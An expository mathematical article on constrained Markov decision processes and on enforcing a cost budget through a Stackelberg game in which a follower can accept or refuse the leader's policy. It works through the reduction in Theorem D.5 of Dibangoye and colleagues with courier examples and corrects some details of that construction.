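# Enforcing a cost budget through a second player who can refuse

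## Cost budgets and leader-follower games

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a series of decisions made under uncertainty, where the decision-maker tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a tutorial post, gives the example of a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus without wrecking the economy. Another example is a driverless car that has to be safe as well as fast and comfortable.

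A cost budget is normally part of the decision-maker's own problem, as a rule about which plans are allowed. In game theory, such a rule can instead come from the interests of a second party whose agreement the decision-maker needs. Comparing the two approaches requires terms from planning and from the theory of commitment.

### Planning with a budget

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The process then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In general, its choices may depend on the whole history and may be random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a memoryless deterministic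 policy always takes the same action in a given state.

Since the process may run for ever, most treatments discount the future: a reward that arrives after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ somewhere between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of an immediate one. The expected reward of a policy that starts in state $s_0$ is

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \bigr].$$

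A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action and a budget $\nu$. Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, write the whole object as the list $(S, A, p, r, c, \nu, \gamma, s_0)$. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward,

$$V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\, c(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, c(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, c(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \bigr],$$

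and the task is to make $V_r(\pi)$ as large as possible subject to $V_c(\pi) \le \nu$. The difference $\nu - V_c(\pi)$ is the policy's slack. Negative slack means that the policy breaks the constraint.

Searching over policies directly is awkward, because both totals depend on the action probabilities in a complicated way. A change of variables gets rid of the difficulty. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Expected reward is then just $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and expected cost is $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. The visit frequencies cannot be arbitrary numbers, since the visits to a state have to match the visits that begin there plus the discounted flow in from other states. The problem becomes

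$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mathbf{1}[s'=s_0] + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le \nu.$$

This is a linear program, which means it maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Computers can solve such programs in time that grows polynomially with their size. The mathematician Eitan Altman developed much of the theory of constrained Markov decision processes. His *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) treats total expected cost in general, with discounted cost as a special case.

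The solution gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_b x(s,b)$. In states that the process never visits, the policy can take any action. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this memoryless policy reproduces the frequencies exactly, so the best memoryless policy in a CMDP does as well as any policy with memory.

Randomizing can earn more reward within a budget. The same post has a two-state example, to which we can add starting probabilities of 3/4 for the left state and 1/4 for the right. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first step counts. On the left, the decision-maker can stay put, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, there is no choice to make, and the reward is 1 and the cost is −1. The budget is zero. Always moving has an expected cost of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, which exceeds the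 budget. Never moving stays within the budget and earns 1/4. Moving with probability 1/3 uses up the budget exactly and earns 1/2, twice as much as the only deterministic policy within the budget.

To see why, we can plot every policy's expected cost against its expected reward. The points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The budget is a vertical line through the polygon, and the best point within the budget usually lies where that line crosses an edge, between two corners. With a single budget, a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough. Some designers would still rather not randomise because a random decision is hard to account for, but ruling out randomisation makes the computation much harder.

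Subtracting a penalty for cost from the decision-maker's reward is not enough to enforce the budget. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the single reward $r - \lambda c$. In the example, the correct penalty is $\lambda = 1$, so moving earns 1 − 1 = 0 and staying also earns 0. Every policy therefore scores the same, and the best policy within the budget is tied with the one that always moves and exceeds it.

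### In expectation or in every run

$V_c$ is an average over all possible runs of the process, so a single run can cost far more. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety limit for software that learns a policy by trial and error. A limit on expected cumulative cost is among the most popular. A much stricter limit requires the cumulative cost to stay within the budget with probability one.

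Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use a simple example to show the difference between limiting expected damage and limiting damage in every run. An agent repeatedly chooses between left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, and right, which ends the episode. If expected damage may not exceed $c$, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$. For a limit of 5, that probability is 5/6, so one run in six does no damage and about one in three does more than five units. If instead no run may do more than five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, which requires the agent to count its moves. The only memoryless policy that meets this stricter limit always goes right, and it earns the least.

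A budget on expected cost limits how often single runs can far exceed it. If costs are never negative, at most one run in ten can cost ten times the budget or more (Markov's inequality). A designer can also choose the cost so that a limit on its average implies a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and aerial robots, each of $T+1$ steps costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ in a safe one, and the budget is zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot be larger than that. The limit on the expected number can be much stricter than the same limit on the probability. If a policy enters an unsafe state in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for fifty steps,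 it meets a 1% limit on the probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, far above $\delta = 0.01$.

### Commitment, responses and ties

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a policy, and the other (the follower) sees it and then responds. The leader cannot change her policy after the follower has responded. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea to argue that a firm gains if it can fix its output before its rival does.

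*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage with a game in which each player has two actions. Each cell shows the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader does better with U whatever the follower does. The follower foresees this and plays L, and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to D, the follower's best response, the choice that gives him the highest payoff against her policy, is R, and she gets 2. Merely announcing D would not work, because the follower knows that a leader who could still switch to U would do so.

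She can do better by committing to a probability. If she plays D with probability $q$, the follower expects $q$ from R and $1-q$ from L. He prefers R whenever $q$ is above one half, and she then expects $3(1-q) + 2q = 3 - q$, which is 2.49 at $q = 0.51$. This works only if he sees the probability but not the outcome of the draw. If he saw the outcome, he would answer U with L, and she could never average more than 2.

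At $q = 1/2$, the follower is indifferent between R, which gives the leader 2.5, and L, which gives her 0.5. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, he breaks ties in the leader's favour, so one half is her best commitment. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, he breaks ties against her. She can then get as close to 2.5 as she likes by choosing $q$ slightly above one half, but she has no best commitment because none reaches 2.5. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, shows for a broad class of games that an equilibrium always exists under the favourable convention but need not exist under the unfavourable one.

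The same definitions carry over to games that unfold step by step. Write $V_L$ and $V_F$ for the two players' expected discounted payoffs and $\pi_L$ and $\pi_F$ for their policies. The follower's best responses are

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_L) = \arg\max_{\pi_F} V_F(\pi_L,\pi_F),$$

and the leader's value under each convention is

$$\text{strong: } \max_{\pi_L}\ \max_{\pi_F \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)} V_L(\pi_L,\pi_F), \qquad \text{weak: } \sup_{\pi_L}\ \min_{\pi_F \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi_L)} V_L(\pi_L,\pi_F).$$

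Dibangoye and colleagues work with the strong version, as does most of the computational literature.

The game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that the two values coincide for almost all payoff tables, as they do at 2.5 in Conitzer's game. But the commitment that achieves this value can be unstable. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader's best commitment under the strong convention is unique, and if it involves randomising, it is unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off.

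The usual remedy is for the leader to give up a little payoff, by committing to 0.51 instead of 0.5, so that the response she wants becomes the follower's only best response. This works when a suitable nearby commitment exists, but there may be none if the rules of the problem restrict her choices. Payoffs designed for a purpose, rather than drawn at random, can also leave the follower exactly indifferent.

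### The right to stay out

Conitzer's follower has to play either L or R. Economists who study contracts usually also let the second party refuse the arrangement. If it refuses, each player receives its refusal payoff, which modellers often set at zero for the second party. The participation constraint, also known as individual rationality, requires that the second party expect at least its refusal payoff from taking part.

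In *Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022), for example, a ride-hailing company assigns rides to a driver who cannot choose among them but can quit. The company may send him to an isolated area as long as later rides make up for it. It loses nothing by considering only plans under which he never quits, because it could replace any plan that relies on his quitting with one that stops assigning him rides at that point. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, classify this as a very restricted leader-follower game, in which the follower can only stay or quit.

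The driver can leave at any moment, so his constraint has to hold in every state and after every history. A CMDP's budget applies only once, to the policy's expected total cost from the start, so it most closely resembles the constraint of a party who decides only at the outset whether to take part.

### Translating one problem into another

A budget and a participation constraint are both inequalities on an expected total, but showing that one can replace the other requires a reduction, which translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. Reductions are easiest to state for yes-or-no questions. For a CMDP, the question is whether some policy has expected reward at least $R$ and expected cost at most $\nu$.

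The proof must show that if the original instance has a solution, so does the translated one, and that if the translated instance has a solution, so does the original. Without the second direction, a translation that turned every instance into a trivial "yes" would pass. The linear program for CMDPs works in both directions, because every policy within the budget yields visit frequencies that satisfy the constraints, and every table of numbers that satisfies the constraints yields a policy within the budget. The robots' cost function works in only one direction, because every policy within the cumulative limit also meets the limit on the chance of trouble, but some policies that meet the latter exceed the cumulative limit.

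When the translation is quick to compute, we can also use a reduction to judge how hard a problem is. Conitzer notes that any problem that reduces to a linear program can be solved with the fast algorithms for linear programs. In the other direction, if a problem known to be hard reduces to a new one, the new one is at least as hard.

A penalty on cost in the leader's own payoff could not enforce the budget, because it left her indifferent between keeping to the budget and breaking it. The remaining question is whether the budget can be moved into another player's payoff instead. This requires a reduction from the CMDP to a game in which the leader has no constraint and the only check on her cost is a follower who can accept or refuse.

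## The construction and its proof

Dibangoye and colleagues give such a reduction in their appendix, as the proof of Theorem D.5. Given a CMDP with a budget $\nu$ and a target reward $R$, they build a game in which the leader can get at least $R$ exactly when some policy in the CMDP earns at least $R$ within the budget. The follower decides only once, at the start, whether to let the leader proceed or stop her.

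### The game

Suppose first that the CMDP lasts for $\ell$ steps and that there is no discounting. The game puts one new state, $s_0'$, in front of it. In this state the follower accepts or refuses, and the leader's action has no effect. If he refuses, the game ends with $R-1$ for the leader and 0 for him. If he accepts, play moves to the initial state of a copy of the CMDP, where only the leader's actions count. At each step of the copy she earns the original reward $r(s,a)$, and he earns

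$$r_F(s,a) = \frac{\nu}{\ell} - c(s,a).$$

The follower acts first in the game, but the leader commits to her policy before he acts. He sees her policy for the whole copy before deciding, so he can work out what accepting is worth to him. In the games that Dibangoye and colleagues study, the players see the current state but not each other's actions. This makes no difference here, because a follower who has accepted has nothing left to decide.

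His reward at each step is an equal share of the budget minus the cost of the leader's action. Over $\ell$ steps the shares add up to $\nu$ in every run, so if the leader follows policy $\pi$, he expects

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\ell-1}\Bigl(\frac{\nu}{\ell}-c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)\Bigr]=\nu-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\ell-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]=\nu-V_c(\pi),$$

where $V_c$ is now the undiscounted total. This is the slack of $\pi$. Since refusing pays 0, he gains by accepting a policy whose expected cost is below the budget and loses by accepting one whose expected cost is above it. If the two are equal, he is indifferent. The leader has no constraint. She can commit to any policy at all, and her own payoff contains no cost term.

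### A courier with four trips

A courier must make four trips. A fast trip earns a reward of 3 and has a cost of 2, and a slow trip earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 0. The budget is 4. The state records which trip comes next, so even a memoryless deterministic policy can be fast on some trips and slow on others.

The follower's share of the budget is 1 per trip, so he gains 1 from every slow trip and loses 1 from every fast one. With $k$ fast trips, the courier earns $4+2k$ and the follower gets $4-2k$. Let the target be $R=8$, so the courier gets 7 if the follower refuses.

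| Fast trips | Cost | Courier's reward if he accepts | Follower's payoff if he accepts | Follower's response | What the courier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | accepts | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | accepts | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | indifferent, accepts | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | −2 | refuses | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 | refuses | 7 |

Without the follower, the courier would make four fast trips and spend twice the budget. With him, her best commitment is two fast trips, which uses exactly the budget and earns the target of 8. This leaves zero slack, so he gets 0 whether he accepts or refuses, and he accepts because the strong convention breaks ties in the leader's favour. A courier who has to keep to the budget in the original CMDP can also reach the target.

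A penalty on cost fails here, as it did in the two-state example, because at 1 per unit of cost all five rows of the table score 4. The follower's refusal makes two fast trips the leader's best plan, because her payoff drops from 8 to 7 once she plans a third.

Like the CMDP, the game limits only the average cost. If the courier tosses a coin before each trip to decide whether to go fast, the expected cost is again 4 and the follower accepts, but in five runs out of sixteen the courier's cost exceeds 4.

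### Why the two answers agree

The game question is whether the leader has a policy, and the follower a best response to it, that together give the leader at least $R$. The proof has to show that the answer is yes if and only if the answer to the original question about the CMDP is yes.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ in the CMDP earns at least $R$ within the budget. Let the leader commit to $\pi$ in the copy. The slack is at least 0, so accepting gives the follower at least as much as refusing and is therefore a best response. Once he accepts, the leader gets $V_r(\pi)$, which is at least $R$.

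For the other direction, suppose the leader gets at least $R$ when the follower plays a best response. The follower must have accepted, because refusal would leave the leader with only $R-1$. Since accepting was a best response, his payoff is at least 0. That payoff is the slack of the leader's policy, so the policy's expected cost is at most $\nu$. The leader's payoff after acceptance is the policy's expected reward, so that reward is at least $R$. The policy she uses in the copy therefore solves the CMDP problem.

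Dibangoye and colleagues allow the follower only deterministic choices, but the proof also works if he can randomise. If he accepts with probability $q$, the leader gets $q\,V_r(\pi) + (1-q)(R-1)$, which is at least $R$ only if $q > 0$ and $V_r(\pi) \ge R$. A follower who accepts with positive probability must find accepting at least as good as refusing, so the slack is again at least 0.

Any refusal payoff below $R$ would work as well as $R-1$, because the leader could then get $R$ only if the follower accepts her plan. If refusal also gave her $R$, a leader with no good plan could commit to one that exceeds the budget, have the follower refuse it, and still reach the target.

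The leader uses the same policy in the copy as in the CMDP, so the proof works for randomised policies, policies with memory and memoryless deterministic policies, as long as the copy and the CMDP allow the same kind. Theorem D.5 concerns the memoryless deterministic kind. The translation is quick, since it copies the CMDP, adds an opening state and an end, and does one subtraction for each state and action.

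### When the leader prefers refusal

Now let the courier's budget fall to 3 while the target stays at 8. The follower's share is 3/4 per trip, and his total from a plan with $k$ fast trips is $3-2k$, which is 1 for one fast trip and −1 for two. The best deterministic plan within the budget has one fast trip and earns the courier 6, but she gets 7 if the follower refuses. She therefore does best by committing to a plan with two or more fast trips, which the follower will refuse.

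The answer to the yes-or-no question is still correct, since the leader can get at most 7, which is below 8, and no plan within the budget earns 8. But the equilibrium does not provide a good plan. The leader has committed to a plan that breaks the budget, and because the follower refuses it, the leader makes no trips.

To see when this happens, write the leader's payoff as a function of the policy she commits to:

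$$U_L(\pi)=\begin{cases}V_r(\pi) & \text{if } V_c(\pi)<\nu,\\ \max\{V_r(\pi),\,R-1\} & \text{if } V_c(\pi)=\nu,\\ R-1 & \text{if } V_c(\pi)>\nu.\end{cases}$$

Let $V^*$ be the highest reward that any policy can earn within the budget. If the leader has some policy that would make the follower refuse, her equilibrium payoff is the larger of $V^*$ and $R-1$. If $V^*$ is larger, her equilibrium policy solves the CMDP, because it stays within the budget and earns $V^*$. If $R-1$ is larger, the equilibrium shows only that no policy within the budget can reach the target.

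The game answers the yes-or-no question for every target, but it yields the best plan within the budget only if the leader's refusal payoff is low enough. For the courier, any refusal payoff below 4 is low enough, because four slow trips always earn 4 and use none of the budget. Lowering the target has the same effect. With a budget of 3 and a target of 6, her refusal payoff is 5, and she commits to one fast trip and earns 6.

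Randomising would help her a little. If she makes one fast trip for certain and a second with probability 1/2, the expected cost is 3 and she earns 7, the same amount that refusal yields when the target is 8. She still cannot reach the target of 8.

### Discounted play without end

The version for an infinite horizon has to deal with two complications. There is no last step, so the construction cannot divide the budget into $\ell$ equal shares. And the follower's opening decision takes up step 0, so the leader's first action in the copy comes at step 1, where discounting has already reduced its reward and cost by a factor of $\gamma$. Dibangoye and colleagues correct for the delay by dividing by $\gamma$. In the copy, the rewards are

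$$r_L(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{\gamma},\qquad r_F(s,a)=\frac{\nu(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}-\frac{c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

If the follower refuses, the players receive undiscounted rewards of $R-1$ and 0 at step 0, then stay forever in a state where both rewards are zero.

Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the state and action at step $t$ of the CMDP, which is step $t+1$ of the game. If the follower accepts, the leader expects

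$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]=V_r(\pi),$$

and the follower expects

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\Bigl(\frac{\nu(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}-\frac{c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}\Bigr)\Bigr]=\nu(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t-V_c(\pi)=\nu-V_c(\pi).$$

The last step uses $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=1/(1-\gamma)$. Receiving $\nu(1-\gamma)$ at every step forever therefore gives a discounted total of $\nu$. The follower's payoff is again the slack, and both directions of the proof work as before. The only extra requirement is that $\gamma>0$, because at $\gamma=0$ nothing after the opening decision would count and the formulas would divide by zero.

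Suppose the courier now works forever, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 10. The level payment is 1, and dividing by 0.9 gives the follower about 1.11 for a slow trip and −1.11 for a fast one. If the courier alternates, starting with a slow trip, the follower's discounted total is $1-0.9+0.81-\cdots=1/1.9$, or about 0.53, and he accepts. If she starts with a fast trip instead, his total is about −0.53, and he refuses. Both plans have the same long-run proportion of fast trips, but early costs weigh more, so the discounted cost is 9.47 when she starts with a slow trip and 10.53 when she starts with a fast one.

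### Loose ends in the finite version

The proof for the finite horizon leaves some details unsettled. All are easy to fix, but a reader who used the game as printed could get wrong answers.

The share $\nu/\ell$ is correct only without discounting. The CMDPs that the proof of hardness starts from have no discounting in the finite case, so the theorem is safe. Yet the paper's general definition of a leader-follower game requires a discount factor below 1, and with such a factor the equal shares have a discounted total of

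$$\frac{\nu}{\ell}\bigl(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{\ell-1}\bigr)=\frac{\nu}{\ell}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a positive budget and more than one step, this is less than $\nu$, and the follower is too strict. Take the four-trip courier with a budget of 4 and $\gamma=0.9$, and leave the opening decision aside for the moment. The shares are worth 3.44 in total. Going fast on the first two trips costs 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, which is within the budget, but the follower would lose 0.36 by accepting and so refuses. The correct share is the number $b$ whose discounted total over $\ell$ steps is $\nu$:

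$$b=\frac{\nu(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{\ell}}.$$

In the example, $b$ is about 1.16, and the follower gains 0.2 from the same plan and accepts it. To also allow for the opening decision, we divide by $\gamma$ as before, which gives $r_L=r/\gamma$ and $r_F=(b-c)/\gamma$. The two published formulas are limits of this one. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $b$ approaches $\nu/\ell$, and as $\ell$ grows, $b$ approaches $\nu(1-\gamma)$.

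An even simpler repair is to add the whole budget to the follower's payoff when he accepts and then subtract $c/\gamma$ at each step. He decides only once, based on the total, so the timing of these changes doesn't affect his choice.

The horizon must also be corrected. Dibangoye and colleagues give the game the same number of steps, $\ell$, as the CMDP, although the follower's decision uses one of them. Read literally, this leaves the courier time for only three trips. With the original budget of 4 and no discounting, the follower's shares then total 3, so he accepts at most one fast trip. One fast trip and two slow ones earn 5, which is less than the 7 the courier gets if the follower refuses. The courier can therefore get at most 7, and the answer for a target of 8 changes from "yes" to "no". The game should have $\ell+1$ steps, while the follower's share stays at $\nu/\ell$ because he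 collects it only in the copy.

The pair of policies in the first direction of the proof need not be a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, although the proof calls it one. If the target is 6, the courier can reach it within a budget of 4 by making one fast trip, and the follower's best response is to accept. But this is not her best commitment, because two fast trips would earn 8. The error doesn't affect the answer to a yes-or-no question. If some policy gives the leader at least $R$ against a best response, then her best policy does too, and a best policy exists because there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic ones. The formal statement of the question requires only a leader policy and a best response that reach the target, which the pair in the proof provides.

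### What the game was for

Dibangoye and colleagues built the game to prove that a computation is hard. They do not propose it as a safety mechanism, and they did not run it with real or simulated overseers. They prove in Theorem D.5 that if a leader may use only memoryless deterministic policies, deciding whether she can reach a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their chain of reductions starts from the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once. They use it to justify the approximate algorithms that they develop in the rest of the paper.

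The preceding theorem, D.4, also turns a CMDP into a game, but its follower cannot refuse, because it has only a dummy action that changes nothing. The leader earns $r(s,a)$ and the follower earns $-c(s,a)$. The problem is to decide whether the players have policies that give the leader at least $R$ and the follower at least $-\nu$. The second condition is the budget with the signs reversed, so the proof takes a few lines.

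In that game the follower's payoff depends on the cost, but he cannot affect it. The bound on his payoff must therefore be imposed from outside, as in the original CMDP. Without that bound, every policy of the follower is a best response, and the leader maximises her reward. The courier would make four fast trips and earn 12, and the follower would get −8. Giving a second player a stake in the budget therefore does not restrain the leader. In Theorem D.5 the follower can also end the game, and this leaves the leader worse off whenever she has an acceptable plan worth more than $R-1$.

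The second player compares accepting with refusing, so only the difference between the two payoffs matters. The game pays him $\nu$ in instalments and sets his refusal payoff at 0. It could instead pay him nothing for accepting, charge him the costs, and set his refusal payoff at $-\nu$, and he would accept exactly the same policies.

Earlier hardness proofs enforce the limit through the payoff for not taking part. They start from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a given capacity. In *An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees*, Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2012) sketch a game in which Player 1 first chooses whether to commence or abort. If she commences, chance picks one of $n$ items with equal probability. If the players pack that item, Player 1 loses an amount proportional to its weight and Player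 2 gains its value. If she aborts, she loses a fixed amount proportional to the capacity divided by $n$. Suppose there are two items, of weights 3 and 2, and the capacity is 4. If the players pack both, Player 1 would lose 2.5 on average (in suitable units) by commencing but only 2 by aborting, so she aborts. If they pack only the heavier item, she loses 1.5 on average by commencing, so she commences.

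The goal in this game is to find the equilibrium with the largest total payoff for the two players, and no leader commits to a strategy, so the payoffs from an abort matter. The sketch gives Player 2 a very large payoff after an abort, but the argument seems to need a low one. With a large payoff, the best total would come from packing too much and having Player 1 abort, much as the courier with a budget of 3 did best by having the follower refuse.

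*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to the accept-or-refuse game, because its leader commits and its follower breaks ties in her favour. She chooses one of $N$ items at random and also commits to including or excluding each item. One of the follower's opening actions leads to the chosen item. If she chooses all items with equal probability, his expected payoff from this action is minus the total weight of the included items. Each of his $N$ other actions gives him $-W$, where $W$ is the weight budget, and gives her nothing. He therefore lets her proceed exactly when the included items weigh no more than $W$.

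This game has no chance move, so the follower also has to keep the leader's randomisation even. If she chooses one item more often than the others, the follower's action for that item becomes more attractive. Bošanský and colleagues make the reward for this action large enough that he would take it rather than let her proceed, and she would get 0. They also check that her best commitment corresponds to a best set of items, a step missing from the proof of Theorem D.5.

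In both knapsack games, the total weight is expressed as an average over a random draw of one item. In the game of Dibangoye and colleagues, cost builds up step by step as the leader's actions change the state, so the follower can enforce the budget of any CMDP.

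## What the guarantee depends on

The proof of Theorem D.5 takes only a few lines because it relies on four rules of the game. The leader cannot revise her policy, the follower breaks ties in her favour, refusal ends the process at a known cost, and the follower judges a policy by its expected cost. Changing any one of these rules in the courier's game makes the follower enforce a different limit, or none.

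From here on, the courier gets 0 instead of 7 if the follower refuses. As before, if she makes $k$ of the four trips fast, she earns $4+2k$, the cost is $2k$, and with a budget of 4 the follower gets $4-2k$.

### A leader who can change course

Once the follower has accepted, the courier's own payoff gives her no reason to make slow trips. If she can still change her plan, she makes four fast trips whatever she announced. She earns 12 and incurs a cost of 8, and the follower loses 4. He can work this out in advance, so he refuses every plan and both get 0, even though four slow trips would have given each of them 4.

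von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that in almost all finite games a leader who can commit does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. For the courier, the difference is the full 8. If she and the follower chose at the same moment, her best answer to any chance of acceptance would be four fast trips, so he would refuse and she would get nothing.

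She doesn't have to commit to the whole route. If she can commit only to the first two trips, she can make them slow. The follower then foresees two fast trips, at a cost of 4, and accepts, so she earns 8, as much as with full commitment. If she can commit only to the first trip, he foresees three fast trips, at a cost of 6, and refuses. He accepts only if the trips she leaves open fit the budget when she makes them in the way that suits her best.

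Partial commitment can also be a rule. A courier who commits to "at most two fast trips" and decides later which trips to make fast will also get the follower's acceptance. A rule of "either no fast trips or four" is useless, because she would choose four. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) analyses leaders who first commit to a set of actions and later choose one from it. When the available sets have a simple structure, the leader's payoff lies between what she gets with full commitment and what she gets when both players move at once. With other sets, some equilibria leave her worse off than if both had moved at once. This cannot happen if the players always settle on the continuation she likes best.

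A contract can replace commitment. Each fast trip beyond the plan earns the courier 2 more than a slow one, so a fine of more than 2 per extra fast trip keeps her to the plan. This fine applies only to fast trips beyond the accepted plan, whereas the cost penalty that failed in the earlier examples applied to every unit of cost. Somebody must observe the trips for the fine to work.

### Ties at the edge of the budget

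Two fast trips cost exactly the budget of 4, so the follower gets 0 whether he accepts or refuses. If he refuses whenever he is indifferent, he accepts only plans that cost strictly less than the budget. A courier who cannot randomise then makes only one fast trip and earns 6 instead of 8. If she can randomise, she makes one fast trip for certain and a second with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The expected cost is $4-2\varepsilon$, the follower gains $2\varepsilon$ by accepting, and she earns $8-2\varepsilon$. She can get as close to 8 as she likes, but she has no best plan, because he refuses at $\varepsilon=0$.

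The tie arises whenever the leader can randomise and could earn more by breaking the budget. If her best policy within the budget left some slack, she could mix in a little of the more rewarding policy and earn more without exceeding the budget, so that policy would not have been her best. Her best policy therefore uses the whole budget, which makes the follower indifferent.

Bulinski and colleagues also prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random, a best commitment that doesn't randomise is stable with probability one. The courier's plan of two fast trips doesn't randomise, but it is unstable because the follower's payoffs come from a budget that two fast trips use up exactly. *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (2022) has a stay-or-exit game with a similarly exact tie. The leader's best commitment makes staying worth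 exactly 0 to the follower, the same as leaving, and she earns 4.5 because he breaks the tie by staying.

#### What a concession costs

Let $\pi^*$ be a best policy within the budget, with reward $V^*$, and let $\pi_0$ be any policy whose expected cost is below the budget. If the leader follows $\pi_0$ with probability $w$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise, her slack is at least $w\,(\nu-V_c(\pi_0))$. To secure a slack of $\delta$ she can choose $w=\delta/(\nu-V_c(\pi_0))$, and she gives up

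$$\frac{\delta}{\nu-V_c(\pi_0)}\,\bigl(V^*-V_r(\pi_0)\bigr).$$

For the courier, $\pi_0$ can be four slow trips, with a slack of 4 and a reward of 4. The formula then gives a loss of $\delta\,(8-4)/4=\delta$, so she loses one unit of reward for each unit of slack.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of the same form for all finite leader-follower games. A game's inducibility gap $\Delta$ is the largest margin such that, whichever response the leader wants, she can make it better for the follower than every alternative by at least $\Delta$. In the courier's game the gap is 4, since four slow trips make acceptance better by 4 and four fast trips make refusal better by 4. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader can make the response she wants better for the follower by a margin of $\delta<\Delta$ and lose at most $\delta/\Delta$.

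Requiring a fixed margin, such as a slack of at least 0.1, gives the leader a best plan again. Without the margin she has none, because there is no smallest positive slack. The margin also protects her against a follower who sometimes makes small mistakes.

#### When there is nothing to concede

When the budget is zero, the only plan within it is four slow trips, which cost exactly 0, so no plan leaves any slack. The follower is then indifferent between accepting and refusing, and the courier cannot break the tie in her favour by randomising. If he accepts with probability $q$, she earns $4q$, so every payoff from 0 to 4 is possible in some equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir found that the leader's possible payoffs always form an interval, and the interval is wide here because of how the follower's payoff is designed. This case matters in practice because the natural way to forbid an action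 altogether is to give it a positive cost and set the budget at zero.

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives a test for whether a concession can work. A linear program finds the largest margin $u$ by which the leader can make a given response better for the follower than every other response. The leader can make that response the follower's only best one exactly when $u$ is positive. In the accept-or-refuse game, the largest margin for acceptance is the budget minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, which can be found by solving an unconstrained MDP.

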